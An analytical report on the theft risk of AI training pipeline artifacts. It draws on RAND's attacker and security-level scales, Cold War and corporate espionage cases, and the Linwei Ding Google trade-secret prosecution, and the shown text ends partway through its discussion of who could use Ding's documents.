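# Which parts of an AI training pipeline are worth stealing as models become more capable

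## What a training pipeline produces and who might steal it

A training pipeline is the series of steps a developer takes to turn raw text, images and computer code into a working AI model. Its best-known product is the file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes the weights as billions or trillions of numerical dials, which an algorithm adjusts until the system can predict and eventually generate human-like content. Along the way, the developer also builds up collections of data, programs, practice tasks, intermediate copies of the model and a good deal of unwritten know-how. An artifact, as the term is used here, is anything the pipeline produces or depends on that someone could copy.

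Thieves have the most reason to target frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable systems of their time. American developers generally keep the weights of such models on private servers and let customers use the models only through an app or a programming interface. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of Swiss public-sector models, notes that even the strongest open releases typically come without the data, code and recipes behind them. Most public knowledge of what a whole pipeline contains therefore comes from the few groups that document theirs.

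### From raw data to a released model

Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, gave one of the fuller accounts of a large model in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). The larger of its two main models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, has 1.02 trillion parameters (learned numbers).

Xiaomi began with 30 trillion tokens of data, a token being a word or a piece of one. The first 27 trillion were text from web pages, books, academic papers and code, and the rest mixed text with images, video and audio. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released every stage of a smaller model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Their paper, *Olmo 3*, distinguishes the data pool (9 trillion tokens of cleaned source material) from the data mix that the model sees (about 6 trillion tokens, with some sources repeated and others cut back). Much of a pool is public or for sale, so a thief gains mainly the cleaning and the choices in the mix.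 To use either, the thief must already have a training cluster and people who can run it. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 high-end chips, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million.

Code and training recipes turn the data into a model. The code for Apertus 1.5 is in fourteen public repositories and covers data preparation, training and evaluation. A recipe specifies how much of each kind of data to use, in what order and with what settings. *Puro-2B* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot reconstruct the training of popular open-weight families such as Qwen and Llama, because the developers withhold the exact data, the order of the samples and the full training state. Someone who stole code and recipes would still need the data and the computing power.

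Some of the most useful parts of a recipe are very small. Xiaomi started training with a standard optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights after each batch of data, then found in preliminary experiments that it lost efficiency as batches grew. Xiaomi switched to a different optimizer partway through. Earlier research had reported that such a switch can damage a model, but Xiaomi saw no sudden jump in training error. A competitor could act on that one finding, and an engineer could leak it from memory. This is an example of an algorithmic insight, a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. An insight that its owner keeps private is also called an algorithmic secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research institute RAND, finds that such insights are scattered through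 code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A thief would still need computing power, data and engineering talent to turn an insight into a model.

During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints in case hardware fails. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at a given moment, sometimes with the extra state needed to resume training. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 54-day stretch of Meta's Llama 3 training in which 419 of 466 interruptions were unexpected failures. It also reports that, in a common setup, the weights take 2 bytes per parameter, while the optimizer's records and a more precise copy of the weights take another 12. At that rate, a model as large as MiMo-V2.6-Pro would need about 2 terabytes for the weights alone and 14 for a full snapshot, which the training system writes to remote storage in many pieces. A thief who wants only to run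 the model needs just the weights. For a thief who wants to continue training it, *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that resuming without the optimizer's records can cause large spikes or noisy updates. Further training also requires a training cluster, suitable code and more data.

The first large training run produces a base model, which the developer has not yet taught to follow instructions or refuse requests. It too is a set of weights that anyone with enough hardware can run, but it makes a poor assistant, and a thief would need skill, data and computing power to finish training it. A group that has all three can turn one base model into several kinds of model. Ettinger and colleagues made three from theirs: one that reasons at length, one that answers briefly and one for research on reinforcement learning. Developers sometimes withhold the base model even when they release the finished one.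 For example, Alibaba released the final weights of Qwen 3 32B but not its base model.

Xiaomi next trained its model on records of AI agents at work, and then on reinforcement-learning (RL) environments, which are practice tasks that come with the tools to attempt them and a grader that scores each attempt. An environment is a bundle of software and files, and a developer may have thousands of them. Xiaomi built tasks from public code repositories and its own employees' requests, and added others from public collections and licensed data vendors, so outside firms had access to some of these tasks from the beginning. Environments are useful to someone who already has a fairly capable model and the hardware to run its attempts. Xiaomi's RL run generated about 25,000 attempts at each step and cost $2.6 million.

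The result is the final weights, which are conceptually one large file but usually stored in parts. RAND's earlier study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), names only two things a thief needs to run a stolen model. These are computing power for inference, which means running a trained model, and knowledge of the architecture, the model's underlying structure, which the thief might infer from the weights. *Kimi K3*, the model card for an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Tom's Hardware's *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* reports an estimate that the model needs close to 1.5 terabytes of memory, and concludes that rather few organisations could run it at scale. Those figures imply about half a byte per parameter, a quarter of what Han and colleagues allow for weights during training, and compressing weights makes a model cheaper to run and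 quicker to copy.

Developers often then make smaller versions by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Xiaomi trained Alibaba's 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on data generated by MiMo. The Qwen model's score on AutomationBench, a test of general office workflows, rose from 5.0% to 30.3%. At 2 bytes per parameter, the model occupies about 18 gigabytes, so a thief could run it on a single good workstation.

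The teacher's outputs are a separate artifact. They may include reasoning traces, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. Ettinger and colleagues used long reasoning traces to train their reasoning model. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) computed its teachers' numerical scores for possible next tokens once, stored them, and reused them for every smaller model that learned from the same teacher. To profit from these outputs, which are text or tables of numbers, a thief needs a model to train on them, though not necessarily a very large one.

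### Attackers and the defences that match them

RAND's 2024 study sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and the 2026 study reuses the scale.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access |
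| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure without access; for an insider, access without much infrastructure |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources such as legal cover |
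| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The figures describe a single operation, not the organisation that mounts it. A capable criminal group that sends out untargeted attacks counts as OC2 on that occasion, and the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The budgets also understate what states can do. As RAND notes, an intelligence service reuses tools and access it has already paid for, so one more operation costs it much less than it would cost a newcomer.

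OC3 covers two very different kinds of attacker, a ten-person criminal gang and a single disgruntled researcher. RAND groups them because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though it acknowledges that the specific measures only partly overlap. Labelling a theft OC3 therefore omits an important fact, whether the thief had to break in.

RAND's five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five attacker classes. An SL1 system can probably stop an OC1 attacker, an SL2 system an OC2 attacker, and so on, with each level adding to the measures of the one below. Insiders enter the threat model only at SL3. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a parallel scale for algorithmic insights, the insight security levels ISL1 to ISL5,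 based on the same attacker classes. A company can aim for different levels on the two scales, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

### Motives

An attacker's capacity is a separate matter from the attacker's purpose, and purpose largely decides which artifact is worth the trouble.

A rival company would steal model weights to save money. Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, estimated in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* that direct access to a leading model's weights would save a thief at least hundreds of millions of dollars. His estimate was for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, both long since superseded. Distillation can also save money, without a break-in. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes growing concern in US industry and government that foreign competitors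 use it to train cheaper, faster alternatives. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies accuse six China-based AI firms of large-scale campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

A state may care less about saving money than about catching up with another state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that better algorithms can partly make up for inferior hardware, which would make research know-how attractive to a country short of advanced chips. A state's motive can be hard to separate from a company's, since a government can steal on behalf of its firms and a firm's gain may also serve its government.

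Criminals want to sell what they steal or extort its owner. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the 2024 study, puts opportunistic, financially driven criminals at the lower end of the range of attackers. They don't need chips or engineers, because they can make money from an artifact they can't use themselves if they have a buyer or a victim willing to pay.

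Finally, someone may want to use a capable model without its safeguards or the developer's restrictions and monitoring. This person has to be able to run the model but has no interest in building the next one. Open-weight models already offer much of that freedom at no risk, so stealing a closed model makes sense for this person only if it can do something the open ones cannot.

### Five questions for every case

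The following sections cover cases of theft and exposure, from Cold War industrial espionage to the distillation campaigns of 2026. Answering the same five questions about each case makes them comparable.

- What did the thief take, or the owner leave exposed? Exposure counts because an unguarded copy shows where protection failed even if nobody can prove that an outsider used it.
- What did the thief need in order to use it? The answer may be hardware, data, skilled staff, a factory or simply a buyer.
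- How soon did it pay? Some artifacts work on the day of the theft, while others need months of further effort.
- How long did it stay valuable? An artifact loses its worth when the field moves past it or when others make the same discovery independently.
- How hard was it to guard? This depends on the number of copies, the number of people who need access for their work, and how noticeable exfiltration would be, that is, moving the stolen material out of the organisation.

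The public record covers only thefts that came to light. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Known cases therefore probably over-represent careless thieves and thefts that left a trail, such as an employee's bulk download, and under-represent covert thefts by intelligence services.

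## Industrial espionage before AI: East Germany, wind turbines and memory chips

Companies and governments stole industrial secrets long before large AI models existed, and some of the older cases left better evidence of what the thief gained. The three cases here differ in what the thief took. East Germany's secret service collected technical documents of almost every kind for two decades. A Chinese wind-turbine maker took the source code of a control program. Engineers who changed employers took a memory-chip maker's production know-how to a competitor.

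### The Stasi's informants and East German productivity

Economists have measured how much East Germany gained from stealing Western technology, which nobody has yet done for AI. Western countries restricted the sale of advanced technology to the communist bloc throughout the Cold War, and East Germany's Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, tried to get it through informants in Western companies and universities. Its foreign intelligence branch logged each item they delivered in a database, with the date, the source's code name and keywords, and the database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall.

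*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) used these records to estimate how far espionage helped East German industry keep up with West Germany. A working paper of the same title (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) describes the method in more detail. The database held 189,725 scientific and technical items. Glitz and Meyersson matched as many as they could of the 2,000 most common keywords, such as "microelectronics" or "metallurgy", to 16 industrial sectors, which placed 151,627 items in at least one sector.

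They then compared the flow of reports with total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. For each sector, they calculated the gap between West and East German TFP and asked whether it narrowed after a period of heavy spying. In simplified form, their equation is:

change in the gap over the next three years = ρ × (reports received in the past three years, per million euros of output) + η × (gap in patenting) − θ × (present gap) + sector effect + year effect

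A negative ρ means that more reports were associated with a narrowing gap. The patent term stands in for each country's own research. The sector effect accounts for lasting differences between sectors, such as textiles and chemicals, and the year effect accounts for anything that changed the gap in all sectors at once. In the working paper, ρ was −0.049, so the gap shrank by about 7 percentage points more over three years in a sector with 1.4 more reports per million euros of output (one standard deviation).

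The published article concludes that, without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) states the same result as a productivity gain of about 15% and puts the return at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The working paper's estimates were less than half as large, at about 6% and 4.6 billion euros, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Even 4.6 billion euros far exceeds the known cost of the spying. The last head of the foreign intelligence branch told a parliamentary committee that its yearly operating budget in the late 1980s was about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks.

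#### A few good reports

According to the article's abstract, relatively few high-quality items drove the gains. The evidence is in the working paper. From 1980, Stasi evaluators graded incoming material on a five-point scale, rating 66.1% of the graded items as average and only 2.8% as very valuable. When Glitz and Meyersson estimated a separate effect for each grade, the coefficient for very valuable items was about −4, roughly eighty times the coefficient for all reports together. Average items had no detectable effect.

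The pattern is less consistent than the abstract suggests, because below the top grade, the effects do not follow the order of the grades. Low-value items were also associated with a narrowing gap, while the second-best grade had no clear effect. Only 40% of the items had a grade, so the economists filled in many of the missing grades using the same informant's average. The finding about the top grade holds in both versions of the test.

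In a talk published by the Hoover Institution (2024), the economist Milan Quentel said that the top 5% of these spies supplied around 60 to 70% of the high-value information. He was presenting unfinished work with Glitz and another colleague on what made the spies effective. Economic spies recruited as students produced worse reports than those recruited later. Quentel's tentative explanation is that a service does better to recruit someone who already holds a useful job than to place a young recruit in a company and hope they get promoted.

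#### Gains nearer the frontier

The detailed results also support the second finding, that spying helped more in sectors where East Germany was already close to West Germany. Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into four groups by the size of the initial gap. The coefficient was −0.388 for the smallest gap, −0.128 and −0.065 for the next two groups, and too small to distinguish from zero for the largest. They infer that engineers in the more advanced sectors were better able to use stolen knowledge.

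Electronics is a useful check on this, because the Stasi put most of its effort there. About 100,000 of the items concerned computers and electronics, a sector in which East Germany was far behind. According to the working paper, West German productivity in that sector was 376% higher than East German productivity in 1972 and 416% higher in 1989, and the 1989 figure would have been 562% without espionage. The stolen material therefore slowed East Germany's decline relative to West Germany but did not reverse it.

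In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, on behalf of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena, asked the Stasi for "documents and samples of the 1-megabit chip". The first delivery, information on the manufacture of highly integrated circuits, came a year and a half later, in May 1988. A sample memory chip followed in June and the chip technology in September. The Stasi's own records describe the order as only partly fulfilled, and the company still had to learn to make the chip.

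#### What the design cannot show

The Stasi chose where to spy, so Glitz and Meyersson's estimate would exaggerate the benefit of espionage if informants were sent to sectors that were about to catch up anyway. They repeated the analysis using only variation in spying that the Stasi was less likely to have planned, such as the placement of informants who were already active in 1970 and the later disappearance of productive ones, and the estimated effects grew larger. They also tested whether the informants' reports predicted productivity in 18 other developed countries relative to West Germany, where East German spying should have made no difference, and found no general relationship.

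Some of the statistical support is thin. The study covers only sixteen sectors, and many of the tests in Glitz and Meyersson's online appendix that use output per worker instead of TFP are not significant at conventional levels. The main one has a p-value of 0.125, so chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about one time in eight.

The data are also sector averages, so they don't show which document helped which factory, or whether a blueprint was worth more than a sample. The three-year windows give only a rough idea of how soon the material became useful. The study provides no evidence on how long it stayed valuable, because its equation assumes that stolen knowledge loses almost none of its value over time. East Germany was also a planned economy under a trade embargo, with an unusually good spy network in neighboring West Germany. A firm that can buy technology or hire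 foreign engineers has less to gain from theft.

The informants would have been hard to stop. The records list 2,968 of them, and half supplied four items or fewer. Most of those working in the West were salaried employees, often mid-level engineers, who had legitimate access to what they passed on. East German sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, which suggests that spying partly replaced domestic research.

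### Sinovel and the turbine software

The next theft is the closest of the three to the theft of a finished AI model, because it involved a single piece of working software. American Superconductor, now AMSC, made software that regulates the flow of electricity from wind turbines to the grid. Its customer Sinovel, one of China's largest turbine makers according to Caixin Global's *Major Chinese Wind Power Firm Convicted of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2018), had contracted to buy more than $800 million of its products and services.

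The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group for Theft of Trade Secrets* describes what prosecutors proved at trial. Two Sinovel employees persuaded Dejan Karabasevic, the head of automation engineering at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, to join Sinovel and bring AMSC's technology with him. On March 7, 2011, Karabasevic secretly downloaded the source code from a computer in Wisconsin to one in Klagenfurt, Austria. Sinovel compiled the code into working software and copied it into several turbines it commissioned in Massachusetts. It also planned to retrofit turbines already in service.

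Sinovel needed very little besides the software. It already built, sold and serviced turbines designed to work with AMSC's technology, and it had recruited an engineer who knew the code. The software could save Sinovel money as soon as it ran in a turbine, and for as long as the company used that design. A company without turbines could have done little with the same files except sell them.

The code was hard to guard because Karabasevic was an insider, a senior engineer at an AMSC company who could reach it from another continent. AMSC would have had to limit or notice the download itself. Linwei Ding, the engineer who took AI computing secrets from Google, was also an insider. But using the stolen software left evidence. The code was in turbines in Massachusetts, and their American builders helped investigators.

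Prosecutors charged Sinovel, the two employees and Karabasevic in June 2013. A jury in Madison, Wisconsin, convicted the company in January 2018 of conspiracy to commit trade secret theft, theft of trade secrets and wire fraud. The two employees were then living in China, and Karabasevic was in Serbia. In July 2018 the court imposed the maximum fine of $1.5 million and a year of probation. *Sinovel Fined for AMSC Trade Secret Theft* (DelGatto, 2018) reported that Sinovel had also agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million in a settlement. It owed a further $850,000 to other victims.

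The court found that AMSC had lost more than $550 million, so the settlement covered about a tenth of that loss. AMSC also lost more than $1 billion in shareholder equity and almost 700 jobs, over half of its workforce. These figures are a poor measure of what the code was worth to Sinovel, because Sinovel was also a customer, and AMSC lost its largest pending source of income when Sinovel stopped paying. A thief who had never been a customer could have copied the same files and done far less harm.

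### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

The memory-chip case concerns manufacturing knowledge, so it is more like stealing research and training methods than stealing a model. Micron, an American company, makes DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. Besides the chip designs, a manufacturer needs a tested sequence of production steps, settings for each machine and rules for how closely it can pack the circuits. Much of that knowledge comes from years of trial and error in a factory.

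In 2015 Stephen Chen, the president of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, left to join United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese chip manufacturer. UMC then agreed to develop DRAM technology for Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese state-owned company that was building a plant costing more than $5 billion. Chen recruited engineers from Micron for the project, including J.T. Ho and Kenny Wang. According to American prosecutors, Wang took more than 900 confidential Micron files. UMC later pleaded guilty and admitted that Ho and Wang had brought Micron's information with them and that Wang had used a file of trade secrets to adjust UMC's design rules.

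In November 2018 the Justice Department announced charges against UMC, Jinhua, Chen, Ho and Wang, and valued the trade secrets at up to $8.75 billion. The outcomes were very different:

- UMC pleaded guilty in October 2020 to a single count of trade secret theft and paid a $60 million fine. Prosecutors dropped the more serious charges against it, including conspiracy to commit economic espionage.
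- Jinhua went to trial before a judge without a jury. In February 2024 the judge acquitted it, because prosecutors had not proved their case.
- Chen, Ho and Wang had not stood trial in the United States by the time of Jinhua's acquittal.

In a separate prosecution, a Taiwanese court convicted UMC, Ho and Wang in June 2020. An appeal court cut UMC's fine from NT$100 million to NT$20 million in 2022. Micron settled its civil disputes with UMC in 2021 and with Jinhua in 2023.

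UMC admitted to a theft that took place inside UMC, during a project that Jinhua was paying for. Jinhua was acquitted, and no court found that it conspired to steal anything.

Profiting from Micron's methods required a factory, specialised equipment and a large engineering staff. Three years after Chen moved to UMC, the Jinhua plant had not reached mass production. The US government then barred American companies from supplying Jinhua without a licence, UMC suspended its part of the work, and the project stalled. The know-how had earned little by then, and nobody can tell how much it would have earned, or how long it would have stayed useful, if the plant had opened on schedule.

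Micron could have restricted file copying, and better monitoring might have caught the download of hundreds of files. It had much less control over what its engineers remembered. Engineers can legally take their general skill to a new employer, and in practice the line between that skill and an employer's secrets is hard to enforce.

### Stealing a product and stealing the ability to make it

The Sinovel and Micron cases suggest a distinction between stealing a product and stealing the know-how to make it. A thief can use a stolen product right away if it has the equipment to run it, but getting a better version takes another theft or developers of its own. Stolen production know-how is useless until the thief has built or bought the means to apply it, but it may then help the thief make many products and improve on them.

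The cases support the first half of that distinction well. Sinovel had turbines ready for the software, while Jinhua was still building its plant. The Stasi study adds that having the means is a matter of degree, since the same number of reports helped sectors more when their engineers were nearly level with West Germany's. The study is also evidence against the idea that know-how automatically makes a thief independent, because East Germany received manufacturing information for twenty years and still fell further behind in electronics.

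The evidence is much weaker for the second half of the claim, that know-how takes longer to become useful but stays useful for longer. Sinovel was quick partly because it was already AMSC's customer, and Jinhua was slow partly because the American government intervened. Neither case covers a long enough period to compare the lasting value of what was stolen, and Glitz and Meyersson assumed from the start that the value lasts.

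In these examples, it is hard to separate stealing a product from stealing the ability to develop it. Sinovel took source code, which a programmer can read and change, so it gained some ability to develop the product as well as the product itself. If Karabasevic had copied only the compiled program, Sinovel would have had something closer to the product alone. The Stasi collected both sample chips and manufacturing documents, and its database does not separate their effects.

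*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) collects 164 publicly known attempts to steal proprietary information from firms, mostly American. In 126 of them, the information reached the intended recipient. Within five years, the victims of these successful thefts saw revenue and research spending fall by roughly 40% relative to other firms in the same industry. Firms that thieves targeted unsuccessfully showed no such decline, which makes it less likely that the victims would have declined anyway.

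These losses were greatest in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli's preferred explanation is that technology in those industries changes slowly, so a stolen secret stays useful longer. They call the evidence suggestive and accept that such industries may just have thinner margins or be less able to invent a way around the loss. If they are right, how fast a field moves could affect how long a stolen secret stays useful as much as whether the secret is a product or know-how.

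Their data are much less informative about thieves. Many recipients were start-ups, universities or government agencies, and only 27 cases involved a suspect company with publicly traded shares, too few to estimate what theft was worth to them. A thief's gain also can't be inferred from the victim's loss, because the two can differ widely. In the working paper, Glitz and Meyersson found that East German spying raised productivity in the East but had no measurable effect in the West; the two countries' firms rarely competed for the same customers. AMSC suffered badly because the thief was also its customer. A ranking of what to protect will therefore depend on whether the defender is trying to reduce the owner's loss or the thief's gain.

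## Linwei Ding and the Google computing secrets

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, was a Google software engineer. While starting a business in China, he copied confidential documents about the supercomputers Google uses to train and run its AI models. Like the engineers in the memory-chip case, he took know-how rather than a finished product. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026, and the judge later threw out half of the counts.

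### From Google to a start-up in Shanghai

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job included improving the efficiency of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers use to train AI models. The job also gave him authorised access to confidential material about the hardware, the software that managed it and the models it supported.

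Ding uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 21, 2022, until May 2, 2023. He copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. According to The Wire China, Matt Linton of Google's security team testified at the trial that pasting the material into notes removed the authors' identifiers and the internal folder names, which Google's monitoring software used to flag suspicious transfers.

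Ding had been looking for work in China since 2020. A recruiter put him in touch with six companies there in 2021 and early 2022, with little success, before finding him a place at Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, an early-stage company. In June 2022 Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. In August its chairman, Yuan Ye, asked him to brief the software team on Google's internal document library. Ding, who had by then uploaded nearly 600 documents, replied that confidentiality rules covered the documents but not what an engineer knew after leaving the job.

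In early 2023 the two men planned to buy many Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer that could train a large language model. They pitched the idea to three investment firms, and none invested. One firm wanted more detail about the implementation to judge whether the project was feasible. Prosecutors later told the jury that Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

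Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and by the end of May was acting as chief executive of his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Zhisuan proposed to develop a cluster management system, software that assigns work to thousands of connected chips. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, with a demonstration video. Prosecutors alleged that the video showed Google's technology and that he set up an email account in the name of a Google vice president to supply his own reference. MiraclePlus accepted him and took a 7% stake. At its investor conference in Beijing on November 24, 2023, Ding proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform and adapt it to Chinese conditions.

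Around the same time, Ding applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, one of the government schemes that reward people for bringing skills and research to China. In his application, he promised to help China reach an international level of computing infrastructure. It later became part of the evidence that he meant to benefit the Chinese state.

### A tip from outside

Google had a chance to stop Ding before he left. In early December 2023, its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to a second personal account. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement saying he had deleted every copy, and the investigator closed the case without discovering the earlier uploads. Later that month, Ding downloaded the documents from his cloud account to his own computer and resigned.

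Google learned of the Beijing presentation from an outside source at the end of December. It searched Ding's full network history only after that, and found a year of uploads. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket, and authorities arrested him on March 6.

Google already had many of the controls a security consultant would recommend. It logged file transfers, limited access from China and had a system for spotting employees whose entry badge and network address were in different places. Ding got around that system by asking his intern to swipe Ding's badge while Ding was in China, and Google did not flag the mismatch with his laptop's location. The volume of data partly explains this, since Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads records about six million events a day. But Ding's uploads were in the logs,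 and a search of his transfers found them quickly once someone had a reason to look.

### What the documents contained

Prosecutors sorted the alleged trade secrets into seven categories, which cover three kinds of equipment:

- **Tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips.** Ding copied specifications for the chip's main components, documents on the design and performance of TPU machines and systems, and design documents for the software that shares work among the chips.
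- **GPU systems.** Google buys its GPUs from another company, but designs the machines that hold them and the software that connects them. Ding copied documents on both.
- **SmartNICs, network cards that relieve a server's main processor of networking tasks.** He copied specifications for a Google-designed chip component on the card and design documents for its software.

None of the seven categories consists of model weights, training data or the recipe for a particular model. The software items are design documents that explain how a program works, whereas Sinovel obtained source code it could compile and run. To use Ding's material, someone would have had to write the programs and build or buy the hardware.

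Published accounts give very different figures for the size of the theft, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files that prosecutors had identified by the first indictment, in March 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | The same uploads in the indictment of February 2025 |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | The total that prosecutors presented at trial for the uploads of 2022 and 2023 |
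| 105 documents, 2,425 pages | The portion that prosecutors alleged to be trade secrets |
| Seven categories | The subjects of those 105 documents, each the basis for one theft count and one espionage count |
| 66 files | The separate upload that Google noticed in December 2023 |

The total of 1,255 comes from Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*, and the page count for the 105 comes from The Wire China. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* mentions more than two thousand pages, evidently meaning the 2,425. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) gives a figure of 14,000 files, which is almost certainly the page count mislabeled as files.

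### Were they trade secrets?

To be a trade secret, information must be secret, its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it, and it must have economic value because others don't have it. Ding's lawyers argued that the 105 documents met none of these conditions. Google had already published some of the information in patents. More than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. Some of these had no confidentiality notice, although Google had marked a cartoon "Confidential". The defence argued that the documents had little value by themselves because the value lay in the billions of dollars Google had spent building the system. Ding's lawyer Lora Krsulich compared the documents to a single piece of a complex puzzle.

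The prosecution answered that the documents would let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years. A defence expert, Steve Novak, found it "very implausible" that anyone could use them to replicate the system or even parts of it. These positions are closer than they sound, because design documents can save an experienced team from many wrong turns and still fall far short of what a small company would need to build a supercomputer.

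The defence also argued that the files were personal notes and that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded them to anyone, or even opened them after the upload. But taking a trade secret is theft if the taker intends to benefit someone other than its owner and knows that this will harm the owner, even if the taker never profits. On January 29, 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

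The verdict establishes that at least some of the material in every category was a trade secret, but not how much a competitor would have gained from it. The number of people with access is also a practical problem, whatever its legal weight. The indictment describes access to the stolen secrets as restricted to employees whose work related to them, which is hard to reconcile with 160,000 people having access to many of the same documents.

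### The espionage convictions fall

Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with 10 for trade secret theft. It also requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body or agent connected with it. Before the trial, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to dismiss the espionage charges, ruling that the foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, according to Courthouse News.

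Ding copied the trade secrets between June 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence of his dealings with Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that at a post-trial hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer Ding's intentions in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors also pointed to the December download, when Ding had already courted state-owned companies and was seeking a place in the talent programme. Chhabria doubted that moving files Ding had already stolen was a new theft, and noted that the government had not presented it to the jury as one.

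On June 29, the judge upheld Ding's theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes his finding of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on August 20 the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, for lack of evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". In January, the FBI had announced the verdict as the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

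Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. They cited the judge's finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his company started, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). That finding probably helps explain the sentence of September 1, which was short for a crime with a ten-year maximum. Ding received a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

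Ding was appealing his conviction when the State Department sanctioned his business network on October 19, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) names the targets as Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities connected with MiraclePlus, and reports that Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their equity or debt. The sanctions law applies to foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant trade secret theft, even without a link to a foreign government. Sanctioning MiraclePlus is a little awkward because prosecutors had told the jury that Ding deceived it as well as Google.

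### Who could have used the documents

A large AI model does not fit on one chip. Developers divide the training among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a chip waiting for data does no useful work. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and keeps them busy 30% of the time. If better networking and scheduling raised that to 45%, the company would gain as much computing as by buying another 5,000 chips.

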